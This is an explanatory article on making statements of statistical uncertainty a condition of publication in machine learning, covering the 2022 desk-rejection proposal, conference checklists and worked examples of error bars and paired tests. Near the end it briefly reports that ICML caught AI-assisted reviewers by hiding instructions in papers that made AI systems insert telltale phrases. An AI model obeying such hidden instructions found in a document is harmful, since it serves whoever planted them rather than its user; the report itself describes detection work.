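# Requiring statistical uncertainty as a condition of publication in machine learning

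## What uncertainty in a machine-learning result is and how it is computed

In machine learning, programs learn a task from examples. Most papers in the field rest on a measured score. For example, a program might sort 90% of a set of photographs into the right class, when the best earlier program managed 88%. These scores depend partly on chance. Different photographs or a second training run would have given a slightly different score, and the uncertainty of the result is an estimate of how different. Many papers report only the score, called a point estimate. Some researchers want conferences and journals to make a statement of uncertainty, or at least the numbers needed to compute one, a condition of publication. *Machine Learning State-of-the-Art with Uncertainties* (Steinbach, Gernhardt and colleagues, 2022) suggests desk rejection, meaning rejection before full peer review, for papers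 that omit those numbers.

The uncertainty discussed here is that of a reported result, such as the margin of error on a model's accuracy. Many models also output a confidence with each prediction, such as a 70% probability that a photograph shows a dog. How far users can trust those confidences is a separate subject with a large literature. A model's accuracy has a margin of error even if the model outputs no confidences.

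### How papers compare models, and where they appear

In a typical paper, the researchers train a model on one part of a collection of labelled examples (the training set) and score it on another part kept out of training (the test set). They print the score in a table beside the scores of earlier models. If theirs is the highest, they usually claim that the method is state of the art, meaning that it performs better than all earlier ones on that task. Most benchmarks fix the training and test sets so that all methods face the same examples. In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) accept this reason for fixing the sets but point out that a fixed test set is still only a sample of the photographs or sentences the method is meant for, while the claim is about all of them.

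These papers appear mainly at conferences. *Beyond Journals* (2026), a study of research evaluation in Hungary, cites a German Research Foundation report that found computer science to be the only field where conference papers play a central role. This is partly because conferences announce deadlines in advance and review papers quickly and predictably. *Learning to Drive on the Wrong Side of the Road* (2021), a history of the practice, quotes Moshe Vardi's remark that conferences have been dominant in computing since the early 1980s.

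A conference of this kind takes papers from the whole field on one day. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) set 25 September 2026 as the date for its 2027 meeting. *Predicting the scale limits of social mechanisms in agent societies* (2026) reports that ICLR grew from about 490 submissions in 2017 to 19,525 in 2026, and contrasts it with *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, a journal where each paper has its own timetable. The International Conference on Machine Learning had 24,661 submissions in 2026 (ICML, 2026). The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) had 30,709 (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei, *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit*, 2026).

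ICLR (2026) reported 76,139 reviews by 18,054 reviewers. The reviewers are unpaid. Some volunteer, and others review because the conference requires authors to. They have several weeks at most, which *Position* (2025) criticizes in its argument for a conference track devoted to refutations. Arbuzov and colleagues assume that a proper review takes two hours. They also note that NeurIPS twice gave a sample of its papers to two separate committees. In each trial, only about half of one committee's choices also got past the other.

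Conferences also have little time to send a paper back for changes. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) explains that letting authors answer objections raised late would have added weeks and derailed the planning of the conference. A conference mostly has to decide on a paper as it stands, whereas a journal editor can ask for a missing standard deviation and wait for it.

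### Where the variation comes from

Suppose a model scores 90% on a test set of photographs. It might have scored 89% or 91% if the test set had happened to include a few more hard or easy ones. It might also have scored differently with another seed, the number that starts a program's random choices. Those choices include the model's initial settings and the order of the training examples, so a new seed produces a different model. A different sample of training data would also have produced a different model, even with the same seed.

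An error bar that accounts for one of these sources may not account for the others. The most common kind is a standard error computed from the test items. *Error bars*, a University of Edinburgh note for students, explains that this estimates how far one fitted model's future performance might differ from its measured score, but does not show whether the method would do as well if someone trained it again.

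Bouthillier and colleagues measured several sources of variation separately on five tasks, from image classification to predicting which protein fragments bind to an immune-system molecule. For each source, they varied the random choices 200 times while holding the other sources fixed. Redrawing the data changed the scores most. Changing the model's initial settings generally produced less than half as much variance (the usual measure of spread), about the same as changing the order of the examples. Redrawing changed the training and test examples together, so this result alone can't show which mattered more. But on the three classification tasks, the spread was close to what would be expected from the size of the test set alone, which suggests that the test examples mattered more.

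The ranking can reverse, though. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a team retrained a language model with different seeds but kept the training text, settings and 1,000 test items the same. The variation between runs was roughly twice as large as the sampling error from the choice of items. So neither source is always larger, and a reader cannot guess which one an unlabelled error bar covers.

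Fixing the seed does not remove all variation between training runs. The Edinburgh note mentions that training code that uses no random numbers often gives different results when run twice on the same data, because parallel hardware rounds its sums in a different order. Many language models also choose their words partly at random, so a trained model can answer the same question differently on a second try. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls this prediction noise. An evaluator can estimate it for each question and average the results, because the random draws for different questions are independent. This method fails for training seeds, because retraining shifts the answers to many questions together. Measuring noise from training seeds directly requires training the model several times, which *Signal and Noise* (2025) treats as too expensive for large language models.

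### Standard deviation, standard error and confidence interval

The standard deviation describes how far individual values typically lie from their average. For n values with mean x̄ it is

s = √( Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² / (n − 1) ).

The standard error of the mean is s/√n, where s is the sample standard deviation and n is the sample size. It estimates how much the mean would vary across repeats of the experiment on fresh samples of the same kind. Collecting more data shrinks the standard error but leaves the standard deviation roughly unchanged.

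With a large sample, the 95% confidence interval for a mean extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the sample mean. With few values, the multiplier has to be larger because the standard deviation is only a rough estimate. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (Krishnamachari, 2026) gives a multiplier of 2.262 for ten values, from Student's t distribution.

Five training runs that score 89.2, 89.6, 90.0, 90.4 and 90.8% have a mean of 90.0%, a standard deviation of 0.63 points and a standard error of 0.28. Multiplying the standard error by 2.776, the multiplier for five values, gives a 95% interval of 90.0 plus or minus 0.79. A paper could correctly print 0.63, 0.28 or 0.79 after a "±" sign, provided it named the measure it used. The Edinburgh note warns its students that papers are sometimes unclear about this. Conventions differ even in careful work. Steinbach and colleagues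 drew bars of one standard error in their main example, which cover about 68% and are half the length of 95% bars.

The "95%" describes how often the procedure works. If many teams repeated the experiment and computed an interval in the same way, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. This does not mean that the true value has a 95% probability of lying in the one interval a paper prints. A Bayesian analysis can give such a probability, but only with assumptions about which values were plausible beforehand. Nor will 95% of future runs fall inside the interval. In the example, it stretches from 89.21 to 90.79, and two of the five runs that produced it lie outside. The interval also leaves out errors that are not due to chance. If test photographs leaked into the training set, or if users take pictures unlike those in the benchmark, the score will be misleading but the interval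 will be just as narrow.

### The binomial formula

For accuracy, a reader can get the standard error from two numbers. Count each right answer as 1 and each wrong answer as 0. If the model has probability p of being right on a randomly drawn item, and the items are independent of each other, the number of right answers follows a binomial distribution. The standard deviation of a single item's score is then √(p(1 − p)), and dividing by √n gives

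standard error = √( p(1 − p) / n ),

where n is the number of test items. Nobody knows p, so the measured accuracy takes its place.

Steinbach and colleagues used a public set of photographs in ten classes, with 3,925 test images. At 90% accuracy, the formula gives a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 3,925), or 0.48 percentage points, and a 95% interval of about plus or minus 0.94 points. They also split the collection into 20 parts of 670 images. For one part, the same accuracy has a standard error of 1.16 points and an interval of about plus or minus 2.3 points, which is larger than many published improvements. Because the standard error shrinks with the square root of n, halving the interval takes four times as many images.

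They checked the formula by training three kinds of network and testing them on each of the 20 parts. With a single seed, the spread of accuracies across the parts agreed with the formula. When they pooled runs from six seeds, the formula consistently underestimated the spread, because it leaves out variation between seeds. The formula is a decent approximation for one model and one test set, and it takes almost no computation, but it does not measure how reliable a training method is.

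Very small test sets and items that come in groups also require a different formula. It is easy to miscount n, which should be the number of independent observations. Krishnamachari describes a student who simulates a million data packets in one network run and reports a tiny standard error with n equal to a million. Because the packets share one set of conditions, the student has only one independent observation. For scores that have no simple formula, researchers often use the bootstrap. They draw repeated samples from the data, with replacement, recompute the score perhaps 10,000 times, and take the range that holds the middle 95% of the recomputed scores.

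### Why two accuracies and a test-set size can fall short

The goal of most papers is to show that one model is better than another, so the uncertainty of the difference matters more than the uncertainty of either score. The Edinburgh note gives an extreme example in which model A's error is lower than model B's by 0.1 on every one of 1,000 test cases. Each model's average error could have a standard error of 0.5, so that their error bars overlap almost entirely, and A would still be better beyond reasonable doubt.

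More typically, model A might score 82% and model B 80% on the same 1,000 questions. If a reader treats the two scores as independent, their variances add, and the standard error of the difference is √(0.82 × 0.18/1,000 + 0.80 × 0.20/1,000), or 1.75 percentage points. The 95% interval for the difference is 2 ± 3.4 points, so B might well be the better model.

But the models answered the same questions, and the questions that both got right or both got wrong contribute nothing to the gap. Say that only A was right on 50 questions and only B on 30, which means that both were right on 770 and neither on 150. Write b for the 50 and c for the 30. A paired comparison, made question by question, gives

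difference = (b − c)/n, standard error = √( b + c − (b − c)²/n ) / n.

The difference is again 2 points, but the standard error is now 0.89 and the interval is 2 plus or minus 1.75. It runs from 0.25 to 3.75 and excludes zero.

The same two accuracies can give a different interval if the counts of disagreement change. If only A had been right on 150 questions and only B on 130, the interval would have been plus or minus 3.3 points, only slightly narrower than in the independent calculation. If A had correctly answered every question that B did and 20 more, it would have been plus or minus 0.87 points. A reader who knows only "82%, 80%, 1,000 questions" cannot tell these cases apart, so the counts of disagreement are uncertainty parameters just as the size of the test set is. McNemar's test, the significance test that Steinbach and colleagues name as the next step after intervals, needs only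 those two counts. If the models were equally good, the probability of a split at least as lopsided as 50 to 30 would be about 3%.

Authors can easily count disagreements between two models they ran themselves. If they copied B's 80% from an earlier paper, they also need B's answer to each question, which they may be unable to get. The paired interval also covers only the uncertainty from the choice of questions, so if each team trained its model once, a lucky seed could still explain the 2-point difference.

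### The numbers a reader needs

What a paper would have to disclose depends on the experiment. The table lists the uncertainty parameters for the common kinds.

| Experiment | Uncertainty parameters | Variation the interval covers |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of one trained model | Accuracy; number of independent test items | Choice of test items |
| Average of some other per-item score | Mean; standard deviation across items; number of items | Choice of test items |
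| Score with no simple formula | Item-by-item results, for a bootstrap | Choice of test items |
| Two models on the same items | Both accuracies; number of items; the two counts of disagreement | Choice of test items, for the difference |
| Repeated training runs | Mean; number of runs; standard deviation across runs; what changed between runs | Seeds, or whatever else changed |
| Two methods run on matched seeds or data splits | Mean and standard deviation of the run-by-run differences; number of pairs | Seeds or splits, for the difference |
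| Training on redrawn data | Score for each redraw; sizes of the training and test parts; how far the redraws overlap | Training data, usually mixed with test items |
| Language model that samples its answers | Number of questions; answers per question; spread within and between questions | Choice of questions and random wording |

When researchers write a paper, they already have most of the entries for a single trained model saved, but they can compute a standard deviation across runs only if someone has done multiple runs.

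### Four strengths of rule

Conferences and journals can ask for these numbers with different degrees of firmness. The mildest policy is encouragement, where the author guidelines recommend error bars but a paper without them breaks no rule. Under disclose-or-explain, authors must state whether they report uncertainty, usually on a checklist, and give a reason if they do not. "Each run costs too much" can be an acceptable reason, so authors must be open about what they report but need not report uncertainty. Under compulsory reporting, an explanation is not enough. The paper must contain the interval or the parameters behind it, and reviewers or editors treat an omission as a defect for the authors to repair or for the decision to reflect. Desk rejection carries the heaviest penalty, because the organisers reject the paper before reviewers assess the rest of it.

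Conferences already use desk rejection for other violations. ICLR desk-rejected 779 papers in 2026, against 19,525 valid submissions, and announced that in 2027 it would reject any papers beyond an author's quota of 20, choosing which ones at random. A quota is easy to check, but invented references, one of the grounds for rejection in 2026, were much harder. ICLR's software flagged suspicious entries but raised many false alarms, so at least three people looked at every flagged paper, and authors could appeal. Software could search for a missing test-set size in much the same way, but someone who understands the experiment would have to judge whether a printed "± 0.28" is the right standard error for the paper's claim.

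## The 2022 proposal to desk-reject papers that omit the numbers

Steinbach and colleagues work in computational science at the Helmholtz-Zentrum Dresden-Rossendorf, a German research centre. They presented their proposal in April 2022 at *Setting up ML Evaluation Standards to Accelerate Progress*, a one-day ICLR workshop. One of the organisers was Xavier Bouthillier, who led the study of benchmark variance described above. The workshop's *Call for Papers* invited opinion papers as well as technical ones and stated that the proceedings were non-archival, so papers in them do not count as formal publications. Reviewers read the submissions, but accepting a paper did not commit ICLR to adopting what it proposed.

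The proposal takes up one paragraph of the paper's conclusion and moves from milder to stricter measures. Steinbach and colleagues first ask conferences and journals to put more effort into teaching reviewers the statistical tools. (Medical journals have run trials of a related measure, specialist statistical reviewers.) They also want conferences and journals to make sure that authors report the central parameters needed to approximate the uncertainty, such as the number of test items. "In an extreme case", organisers could desk-reject papers that lack these parameters. "In the best of all worlds", the community would persuade conferences and journals to require submissions to report the uncertainty itself. The community could then set a standard confidence level for the intervals, or several tiers.

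To avoid desk rejection, an author only has to report a number such as "3,925 test images" and can leave readers to compute the interval. Under the submission requirement, the author must compute the interval too. Steinbach and colleagues regard even that as an intermediate step. They think the norm should be significance testing with high statistical power (a good chance of detecting a real difference), but they accept that this is hard in practice.

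In a paper accepted at the ML Evaluation Standards Workshop, Sebastian Gehrmann, Elizabeth Clark and Thibault Sellam found evidence that advice alone does not change much. They examined 66 papers on text generation from 2021 and found that authors often do not adopt newly established good practices. But in another accepted paper, Edward Raff and Andrew Farris warn against new requirements. They argue that conferences act on assumed ideals without studying whether their actions work, and that conferences should not force authors to submit code. Their objection also applies to requiring uncertainty parameters. Steinbach and colleagues show that intervals can change how a chart looks to a reader, but they have no evidence on what happens to papers, or decisions about them, when a conference requires the numbers.

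### The experiment on ten classes of photographs

The experiment was meant to show that authors can get a usable interval with almost no extra effort. Steinbach and colleagues used Imagenette, which has 9,469 training photographs in ten classes and is a subset of the large ImageNet collection. They compared three neural network designs. ResNet-50 and ResNeXt-50 are convolutional networks, which pass small filters over the image. The third, a small vision transformer, uses self-attention to relate distant parts of the image to each other. They trained each network from scratch for 80 passes through the training images, using the default settings of a public software library.

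A reader who saw only the accuracies would rank the three networks. When Steinbach and colleagues add bars of one standard error, the vision transformer is still clearly the worst, but the bars of the two convolutional networks almost touch. They conclude that the difference between those two "can and should never be reported as significant", which is too strong. When two bars of equal length just touch, the scores are two standard errors apart. If the scores are independent, the standard error of their difference is √2 times that of either score, so the difference is 1.41 times its own standard error. Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 16% of the time, which is not significant by the usual 5% standard. But both networks classified the same photographs, so their scores may not be independent, and a paired comparison could give a different answer. Steinbach and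 colleagues accept this a sentence or two later, writing that a rigorous conclusion requires McNemar's test or something similar.

It is also unclear what the error bars represent. According to the text, they were calculated with the binomial formula from the held-out test images. According to the caption, they are standard deviations across the 20 equal parts of the data, or folds. The formula gives a standard error more than twice as large for a fold as for the test images. A conference that checked only whether a chart had error bars would have passed this one.

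To test the formula, Steinbach and colleagues trained each network on 19 of the 20 folds and scored it on the remaining one, until every fold had been the test set. They did this with six seeds, for 120 training runs per architecture and 360 in total. The formula matched the spread across folds when the seed stayed the same but understated it when the seed varied. They attribute the shortfall to the randomness of training, which the formula does not account for. They call the full procedure impractical for realistic cases because it takes 360 times the computing time, and recommend the formula as an approximation.

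The match with a single seed is weak evidence about variation from the choice of training data, because any two training sets shared 18 of their 19 folds, or about 95% of their images. A method that was sensitive to its training data could have passed this test. The accuracies, pooled over all seeds, were also lopsided, whereas the usual multipliers are based on a normal distribution, or bell curve. Steinbach and colleagues suggest that the overlap between training sets or something systematic in how the networks learn might explain this, and leave the question to future work.

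### The re-analysis of a spotlight paper

Steinbach and colleagues then applied the formula to a result from *How Do Vision Transformers Work?* by Namuk Park and Songkuk Kim, a spotlight paper at ICLR 2022. Park and Kim had built a network called AlterNet by replacing the convolutional blocks of ResNet-50 with self-attention blocks, one at a time. One of their charts shows the accuracy after each replacement on CIFAR-100, a benchmark of small photographs in 100 classes. They wrote that self-attention in the last stage "significantly" improved the accuracy, that one block in the second stage also improved it, and that two or more in the third stage reduced it.

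Steinbach and colleagues read the accuracies off the chart with a digitising program and drew 95% intervals around them. The interval for every version with self-attention overlapped the interval for the plain network. They took this as a sign that AlterNet may not offer the distinct gains the text suggests, which would considerably affect the paper's conclusions. They were surprised that none of the four published reviews had mentioned the problem. They add that this single case should not be taken to represent machine-learning papers in general.

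Overlapping intervals are weak evidence that two models are equally good. The CIFAR-100 test set has 10,000 images. At an illustrative accuracy of 80%, the 95% interval is plus or minus 0.78 points, so two such intervals overlap until the scores are 1.57 points apart. But if the scores are independent, a difference of 1.11 points is significant at the 5% level. A reader who requires intervals that don't overlap is in effect testing at about the 0.6% level, and will dismiss many real differences.

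Checking whether intervals overlap misses even more real differences when both models are tested on the same images. Suppose one version of AlterNet beats the plain network by one point, and exactly one of the two is right on 1,000 of the 10,000 images. AlterNet must then be right on 550 of those 1,000 and the plain network on 450. The paired interval for the gain is 1 ± 0.62 points, and by McNemar's test, equally good models would produce a split at least this uneven about 0.2% of the time. Yet the two separate intervals would still overlap by more than half a point. Paired tests are standard, and Krishnamachari refers students to a 1998 paper by Dietterich on them. But Steinbach and colleagues could not use them on a chart, because it does not show which images each version got right.

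The intervals may also be too narrow for the claim. Park and Kim's conclusion is about where self-attention belongs in a network, so it should hold if someone trains the same designs again. If a new seed typically moved each score by half a point, some of the versions could easily change rank. Neither the binomial formula nor McNemar's test would detect this variation from one set of trained models. So the re-analysis shows that the chart alone does not establish the gains, but leaves open whether they are real.

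The example is a better argument for training reviewers than for desk rejection. Steinbach and colleagues could draw the intervals because the accuracies were in the chart and the size of the test set is publicly known. Under a strict rule, Park and Kim might have had to add the test set's size, 10,000, to their paper, which would then have gone to the same four reviewers. Those reviewers could have done the calculation in a minute or two, but none of their reviews included it.

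### Tiers of confidence and tiers of coverage

Steinbach and colleagues do not say which confidence levels a tiered standard should contain. The common choices are 68%, 95% and 99%. For 90% accuracy on 3,925 images, the intervals are:

- 68%: plus or minus 0.48 points
- 95%: plus or minus 0.94 points
- 99%: plus or minus 1.23 points

The 68%, 95% and 99% error bars are the same standard error multiplied by 1, 1.96 and 2.576. A reader who has one labeled error bar can compute the others, so a paper that moves from the 68% tier to the 99% tier has a longer error bar but gives the reader no new information. The same is true of an average over a few training runs, though the multipliers are larger (4.604 at 99% for five runs).

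Still, if every paper used a single agreed level, such as 95%, readers could compare error bars between papers without checking the label, and nobody could make a result look more precise by choosing the shorter bar. The NeurIPS checklist, as reproduced in *probly* (2026), does not set a level. It allows authors to report bars of one standard error if they say so, though it recommends two. It also advises against calling a bar of two standard errors a 96% interval unless authors have verified that the errors are normally distributed. A 99% tier would make relying on that assumption riskier, because it depends on how often extreme values occur, which is hard to estimate from a handful of runs.

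Tiers could instead differ in the sources of variation that an interval covers. Steinbach and colleagues do not propose this, and the comparison in the table is original analysis with partly invented numbers. It starts from the same accuracy of 90% on 3,925 images, measured in one training run. It then assumes that the model's true accuracy varies with a standard deviation of 0.6 percentage points across seeds and 0.4 across samples of training data, and that all the sources of variation are independent, so their variances add.

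| Sources covered | What authors must do | 95% interval | Claim it can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test items | Report the number of test items | ± 0.94 points | This trained model is about this accurate |
| Test items and seeds | Train the model several times | ± 1.50 points | The method gives about this accuracy with these training data |
| Test items, seeds and training data | Train several times on redrawn data | ± 1.70 points | The method gives about this accuracy with data of this kind |

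Here a reader cannot get from one row to the next by multiplying. Computing the 1.50 from the 0.94 requires knowing how much the score varies between seeds, which only further training runs can show. Tiers of this kind would also let a conference match the evidence it requires to the claim a paper makes. A team that could afford only one training run could still publish, provided it limited its claims to the model it had trained and did not extend them to the method.

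Such tiers are harder to check. An editor can see at a glance whether a caption mentions 95%, but someone has to read and understand the description of the experiment to find out whether five runs used new training data or only new seeds. A conference that put evidence from a full set of 20 folds and six seeds in its top tier would also favour groups with a lot of computing power, because that set took 120 runs per architecture even on a small benchmark.

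### Who would check, and which papers would be exempt

Steinbach and colleagues do not say who would check papers for missing parameters. They want conferences to train reviewers, but desk rejection usually happens before reviewers have read the paper, so the training would help only if reviewers could also send a paper back to the organisers. ACL Rolling Review, the shared reviewing system for the Association for Computational Linguistics' conferences on natural language processing, works this way. Its organisers can desk-reject a paper at any stage, even after the reviews are in.

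ACL's experience with rules on font size and page layout, which are easier to judge than a standard error, suggests that enforcement would be uneven. Its formatting guidelines allow desk rejection of papers that abuse font size, including in figures. Reiter (2026) writes in *please follow the rules for arr acl papers* that authors widely violate the rule on readable figures, and that Reiter recommends desk rejection on finding unreadable ones in a paper under review. Whether such a paper is rejected can therefore depend on who reviews it. Reviewers also raise false alarms. ACL Rolling Review found that papers written in Microsoft Word attracted a disproportionate number of desk-rejection flags, mostly because reviewers were not used to the layout. Every flag created work for the organisers and stress for the authors, and the system stopped accepting the format from March 2026.

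A rule works better when anyone can see whether a paper includes the required item. ACL Rolling Review rejects every paper that lacks a section headed "Limitations", which was optional until the end of 2023. A conference could similarly enforce a labelled line for the number of test items. But it would still have to trust authors to count independent items, and for many scores the number of items is not enough to compute an interval. Steinbach and colleagues work through only one case, the accuracy of a classifier on one test set. They also recommend that authors publish an automated workflow that runs from the training data to the finished plot, as they did. A determined reviewer could use it to recompute the numbers, though few would have the time or the hardware to repeat the training.

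The proposal has no list of exemptions either. Read literally, its rule against "articles" without uncertainty parameters would exclude a paper that consists of a theorem and its proof. The authors almost certainly did not intend this, and it is easy to avoid. ACL Rolling Review, for example, accepts theory papers, surveys and position papers, and lets their authors skip checklist questions that do not apply, such as those on computational experiments.

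Papers that combine theory and experiments are more difficult. A theorist may add one small experiment to illustrate a bound, and a strict rule would give that theorist a reason to leave it out. The NeurIPS guidance reproduced in *probly* has a sensible limit, calling for error bars or tests at least for the experiments that support the paper's main claims. Deciding which claims are the main ones again requires a person who has read the paper.

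### The ACL consultation and what came after

A few weeks after the ICLR workshop, someone in a neighbouring field suggested an even stricter rule. ACL was reconsidering its reviewing system, and its reviewing committee ran ACL's *Survey on the Future of Reviewing* alongside a panel discussion at the 2022 conference in Dublin. The author of ACL's *Comment 220*, an anonymous area chair (someone who oversees the reviews of a group of papers), complained of low standards and too many submissions. They proposed that organisers desk-reject any empirical paper that lacked one of the following:

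- a detailed description of its models
- the same for any new dataset
- statistical tests for every comparison of scores
- an analysis of the errors
- code that reproduces all the results with a single command

This proposal goes well beyond that of Steinbach and colleagues, who would reject papers only for missing parameters and leave tests as a distant goal. It is also clearer about exemptions. The rule would cover only empirical papers, and authors with preliminary results could take them to a workshop. The aims also differ, as the area chair expected the rule to reduce submissions drastically. The area chair admitted that the evidence for the complaint was mostly anecdotal. A team that cannot package its code may decide not to submit, so the rule could reduce submissions without improving the statistics in the remaining papers.

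The idea had little visible support. ACL's *Future of Reviewing Survey* sorted the written comments by topic and counted three in favour of more desk rejection and one against. It listed two more, including Comment 220, separately as calls for "paper triage". Another 24 complained about the poor quality of reviews. Reviewer training, the mildest measure Steinbach and colleagues suggest, drew one comment for and one against. ACL's consultation document called mentoring and training critical, but the skills it listed, such as writing useful reviews, politeness and punctuality, did not include statistics. ACL Rolling Review's *Changes Based On The Acl Reviewing Survey* (2022) included plans for a mentoring system for new reviewers but no statistical rule.

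No conference or journal appears to have adopted the proposal by Steinbach and colleagues. The closest existing rule may be the ACL Rolling Review checklist, on which authors must say whether they report the number of examples in their training, validation and test sets, even for well-known benchmarks. The reason, also given in the Dresden paper, is that a small difference in accuracy may be significant on a large test set but not on a small one. Another question covers error bars, and whether a score comes from a single run, an average or the best of several runs. The rule is disclose-or-explain. An author may answer "no" and explain why, and the instructions state that this is not grounds for rejection. The organisers do desk-reject papers whose authors systematically give neither a section number nor a justification.

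The ACL checklist credits the 2021 NeurIPS checklist and two earlier papers on reporting in language research. It does not mention Steinbach and colleagues, so the resemblance does not show that ACL adopted their proposal. According to ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025), the completed checklist of every accepted paper now appears with the paper, starting with that year's EMNLP conference. Readers can therefore compare an author's "yes" with the results. During review, a misleading answer can lead to desk rejection.

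Conferences have otherwise rejected papers without a full assessment mainly for misconduct. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* allows organisers to desk-reject a paper whose authors fail to cite their own concurrent submissions on a related topic, and to extend the penalty to all of those authors' papers. In 2026 ICML also rejected hundreds of papers because their authors had broken its rules by using AI to review other people's submissions. Semafor's *ai conference rejects papers over ai use* reported that the organisers caught them by hiding instructions in the papers sent out for review, which made AI systems insert telltale phrases.

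## The NeurIPS checklist and the rules of other machine-learning conferences

Since 2021, authors have had to complete a checklist when they submit a paper to NeurIPS, and one of its questions is about error bars. NeurIPS has made the question much more detailed over the years, but authors can still answer "no".

### From one line to nine points of guidance

The NeurIPS 2021 program chairs, who ran the reviewing, explained the origins of the new checklist in *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2021). NeurIPS had introduced a reproducibility checklist in 2019 and statements on social impact in 2020, and the chairs wanted to build on both while placing little burden on authors. They put the new checklist in the paper template so that authors would notice it early and reviewers would find the answers after the references.

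Only one question on the 2021 NeurIPS checklist was about statistics: "Did you report error bars", with the variation between runs with different seeds as an example. NeurIPS (2022) used the same wording. An author could truthfully answer "yes" after including a chart with unlabelled error bars, because the question did not cover what the bars showed or how the author had computed them.

The wording became broader in 2023, when NeurIPS added the phrase "or other information about the statistical significance of your experiments" (quoted in Recht's critical essay *standard error of what now*, 2025). An author who reported only a significance test could now answer "yes" too. But readers of the published papers could not see the answers that year, because authors entered them on OpenReview, the website that handles submissions, and the final version of an accepted paper did not need a checklist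 (NeurIPS, 2023).

In 2024 NeurIPS put the form back into the paper and rewrote the question. Item 7 now asks whether the error bars are "suitably and correctly defined", or whether the paper has other appropriate information about statistical significance. Nine points of guidance follow. Besides the advice on one- and two-standard-error bars described earlier, authors should:

- state which sources of variation the bars capture, such as the split of the data or the model's initial settings
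- explain the calculation, for example a formula or a bootstrap
- give the assumptions, such as normally distributed errors
- make clear whether a bar is a standard deviation or a standard error
- avoid symmetric bars that extend to impossible values

The last point matters for very accurate models. If a model makes 2 errors on 200 test items, its error rate is 1% and the usual formula gives a 95% interval of plus or minus 1.4 percentage points, which extends below zero. Checking the first two points would have caught the problem in the Steinbach chart, where the text and the caption describe the bars differently.

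NeurIPS (2026) uses the same question and guidance, with small changes of wording. Neither version asks for the uncertainty parameters themselves. Item 7 does not mention the number of test items, the number of runs or the counts of disagreement between two models, though an author may well give the size of the test set in answering another item, on data splits. An author who answers "no" therefore need not supply the numbers a reader would need to compute an interval. The guidance also does not ask authors to match the error bar to the claim. A team that trained one model can compute an interval from the test items, label it correctly, answer "yes" and still claim that its training method is better.

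### What authors must do, and what they may refuse

The 2024 and 2026 NeurIPS templates both contain the sentence "The papers not including the checklist will be desk rejected", which was not in the 2022 checklist instructions. NeurIPS does not seem to apply the rule strictly. The *2025 Reviewer Guidelines* (2025) mention that some authors had put the checklist in their supplementary files by mistake, and that reviewers could look at it there if they wished. In 2026 the conference told reviewers not to worry if the checklist, references and supplement were in the wrong order.

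NeurIPS calls a "no" to item 7 "perfectly acceptable" if the author gives a proper justification, and its own example is that error bars would take too much computation. It adds that in general a "no" is not a ground for rejection. However, it warns that a "no" on either of two other items "will not be perceived well by the reviewers". Those items cover whether the abstract's claims match the paper and whether an experimental paper discloses what others need to reproduce its main results. Item 7 has no such warning, so NeurIPS treats missing error bars as more excusable than missing experimental details.

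The instructions are inconsistent in places. The 2026 template calls for a one- or two-sentence justification for every answer, but the online guide, as of April 2026, describes the justification as optional. The general instructions also allow "N/A" when information is not available, so an author who never repeated a run might choose it, but under item 7 "N/A" means that the paper has no experiments.

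In its handbook, NeurIPS (2026) similarly invites reviewers to use the checklist as a tool, reminds them that "no" to some questions is typically not a ground for rejection, and asks them to reward authors for being open about limitations. According to the template for authors, which is worded more firmly, reviewers will treat the checklist as one factor in their evaluation. A reviewer can also count weak evidence against a paper without mentioning the checklist. Reviewers using the 2025 review form had to assess whether the claims were well supported, and weak evaluation was among the listed reasons for a score of "reject". So an author who honestly answers "no" may still get a lower score for the missing evidence, even though the answer itself is not penalized.

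If a reviewer asks for a missing standard deviation, the authors can supply it during the discussion. They cannot upload a revised paper then, and the decision is still based on the original submission, but NeurIPS expects them to update the final version in response to reviews. Since 2024, NeurIPS has required the completed checklist to be published with the paper, so readers can find out if the authors left out error bars and what reason they gave.

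Three papers with the NeurIPS checklist show how different those reasons can be. *ML-AutoResearch* (2026), on training AI agents to do machine-learning research, gives the reason NeurIPS anticipated, which is that the team could not afford to repeat full training runs. It reports the outcome of each task, so a reader could estimate the uncertainty that comes from the choice of tasks. It also reports consistent results across reruns of the evaluation, but these are no substitute for repeated training runs.

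*Sparse Attention as Compact Kernel Regression* (2026) answers "no" on error bars, stating that it reports the average and best result for each method. Each method had already been run with three seeds, so lack of compute does not explain the omission; calculating the standard deviation would have taken seconds. If a table gives both the average and the best of three runs, a reader can estimate the range of possible standard deviations. When the best run is d points above the average, the standard deviation must lie between 0.87d and 1.73d. For an average of 80.0% and a best run of 80.6%, that is between 0.52 and 1.04 points. The 95% confidence interval for the average, using the multiplier of 4.303 for three values, is then between plus or minus 1.3 and 2.6 points. A conference could reasonably refuse a "no" when the repeated runs already exist, but the NeurIPS rule does not distinguish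 this case from one where there was only enough compute for a single run.

*Rollout Cards* (2026), a proposed standard for reporting research on AI agents, omits statistical uncertainty on the grounds that there was no random variation to report. The paper used fixed rules to re-grade results that other teams had already released, and gave exact denominators and score differences. This is a good reason if the claim concerns only those released results. If a reader wants to know how often the same discrepancies would arise on other tasks, the released results are a sample, and the reader needs the denominators to estimate the uncertainty.

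### Rules at other conferences

Other conferences borrowed the question or developed their own. ICML (2023) asked about error bars in the same words NeurIPS had used in 2021. The language-research conference ACL had a separate *Reproducibility Checklist* in 2021, which required authors reporting multiple experiments to address the exact number of training and evaluation runs, and summary statistics "(e.g., mean, variance, error bars, etc.)". The number of runs helps readers judge uncertainty, but a mean alone counts as a summary statistic, so an author could meet that item without reporting any spread.

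AISTATS, a conference on artificial intelligence and statistics, makes reviewers responsible for assessing the statistics. Under its 2024 *reviewer guidelines*, they rated empirical results as significant "with well supported statistical metrics and appropriate baselines", mixed, or generally not significant, and had to explain their concern if they chose either of the two lower ratings. This means someone other than the author makes the judgement. But the rating combines the strength of the statistics with the size of the improvement and the choice of comparisons, so it does not show which papers lacked error bars.

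| Venue and year | What it asks | What happens if error bars are missing |
|---|---|---|
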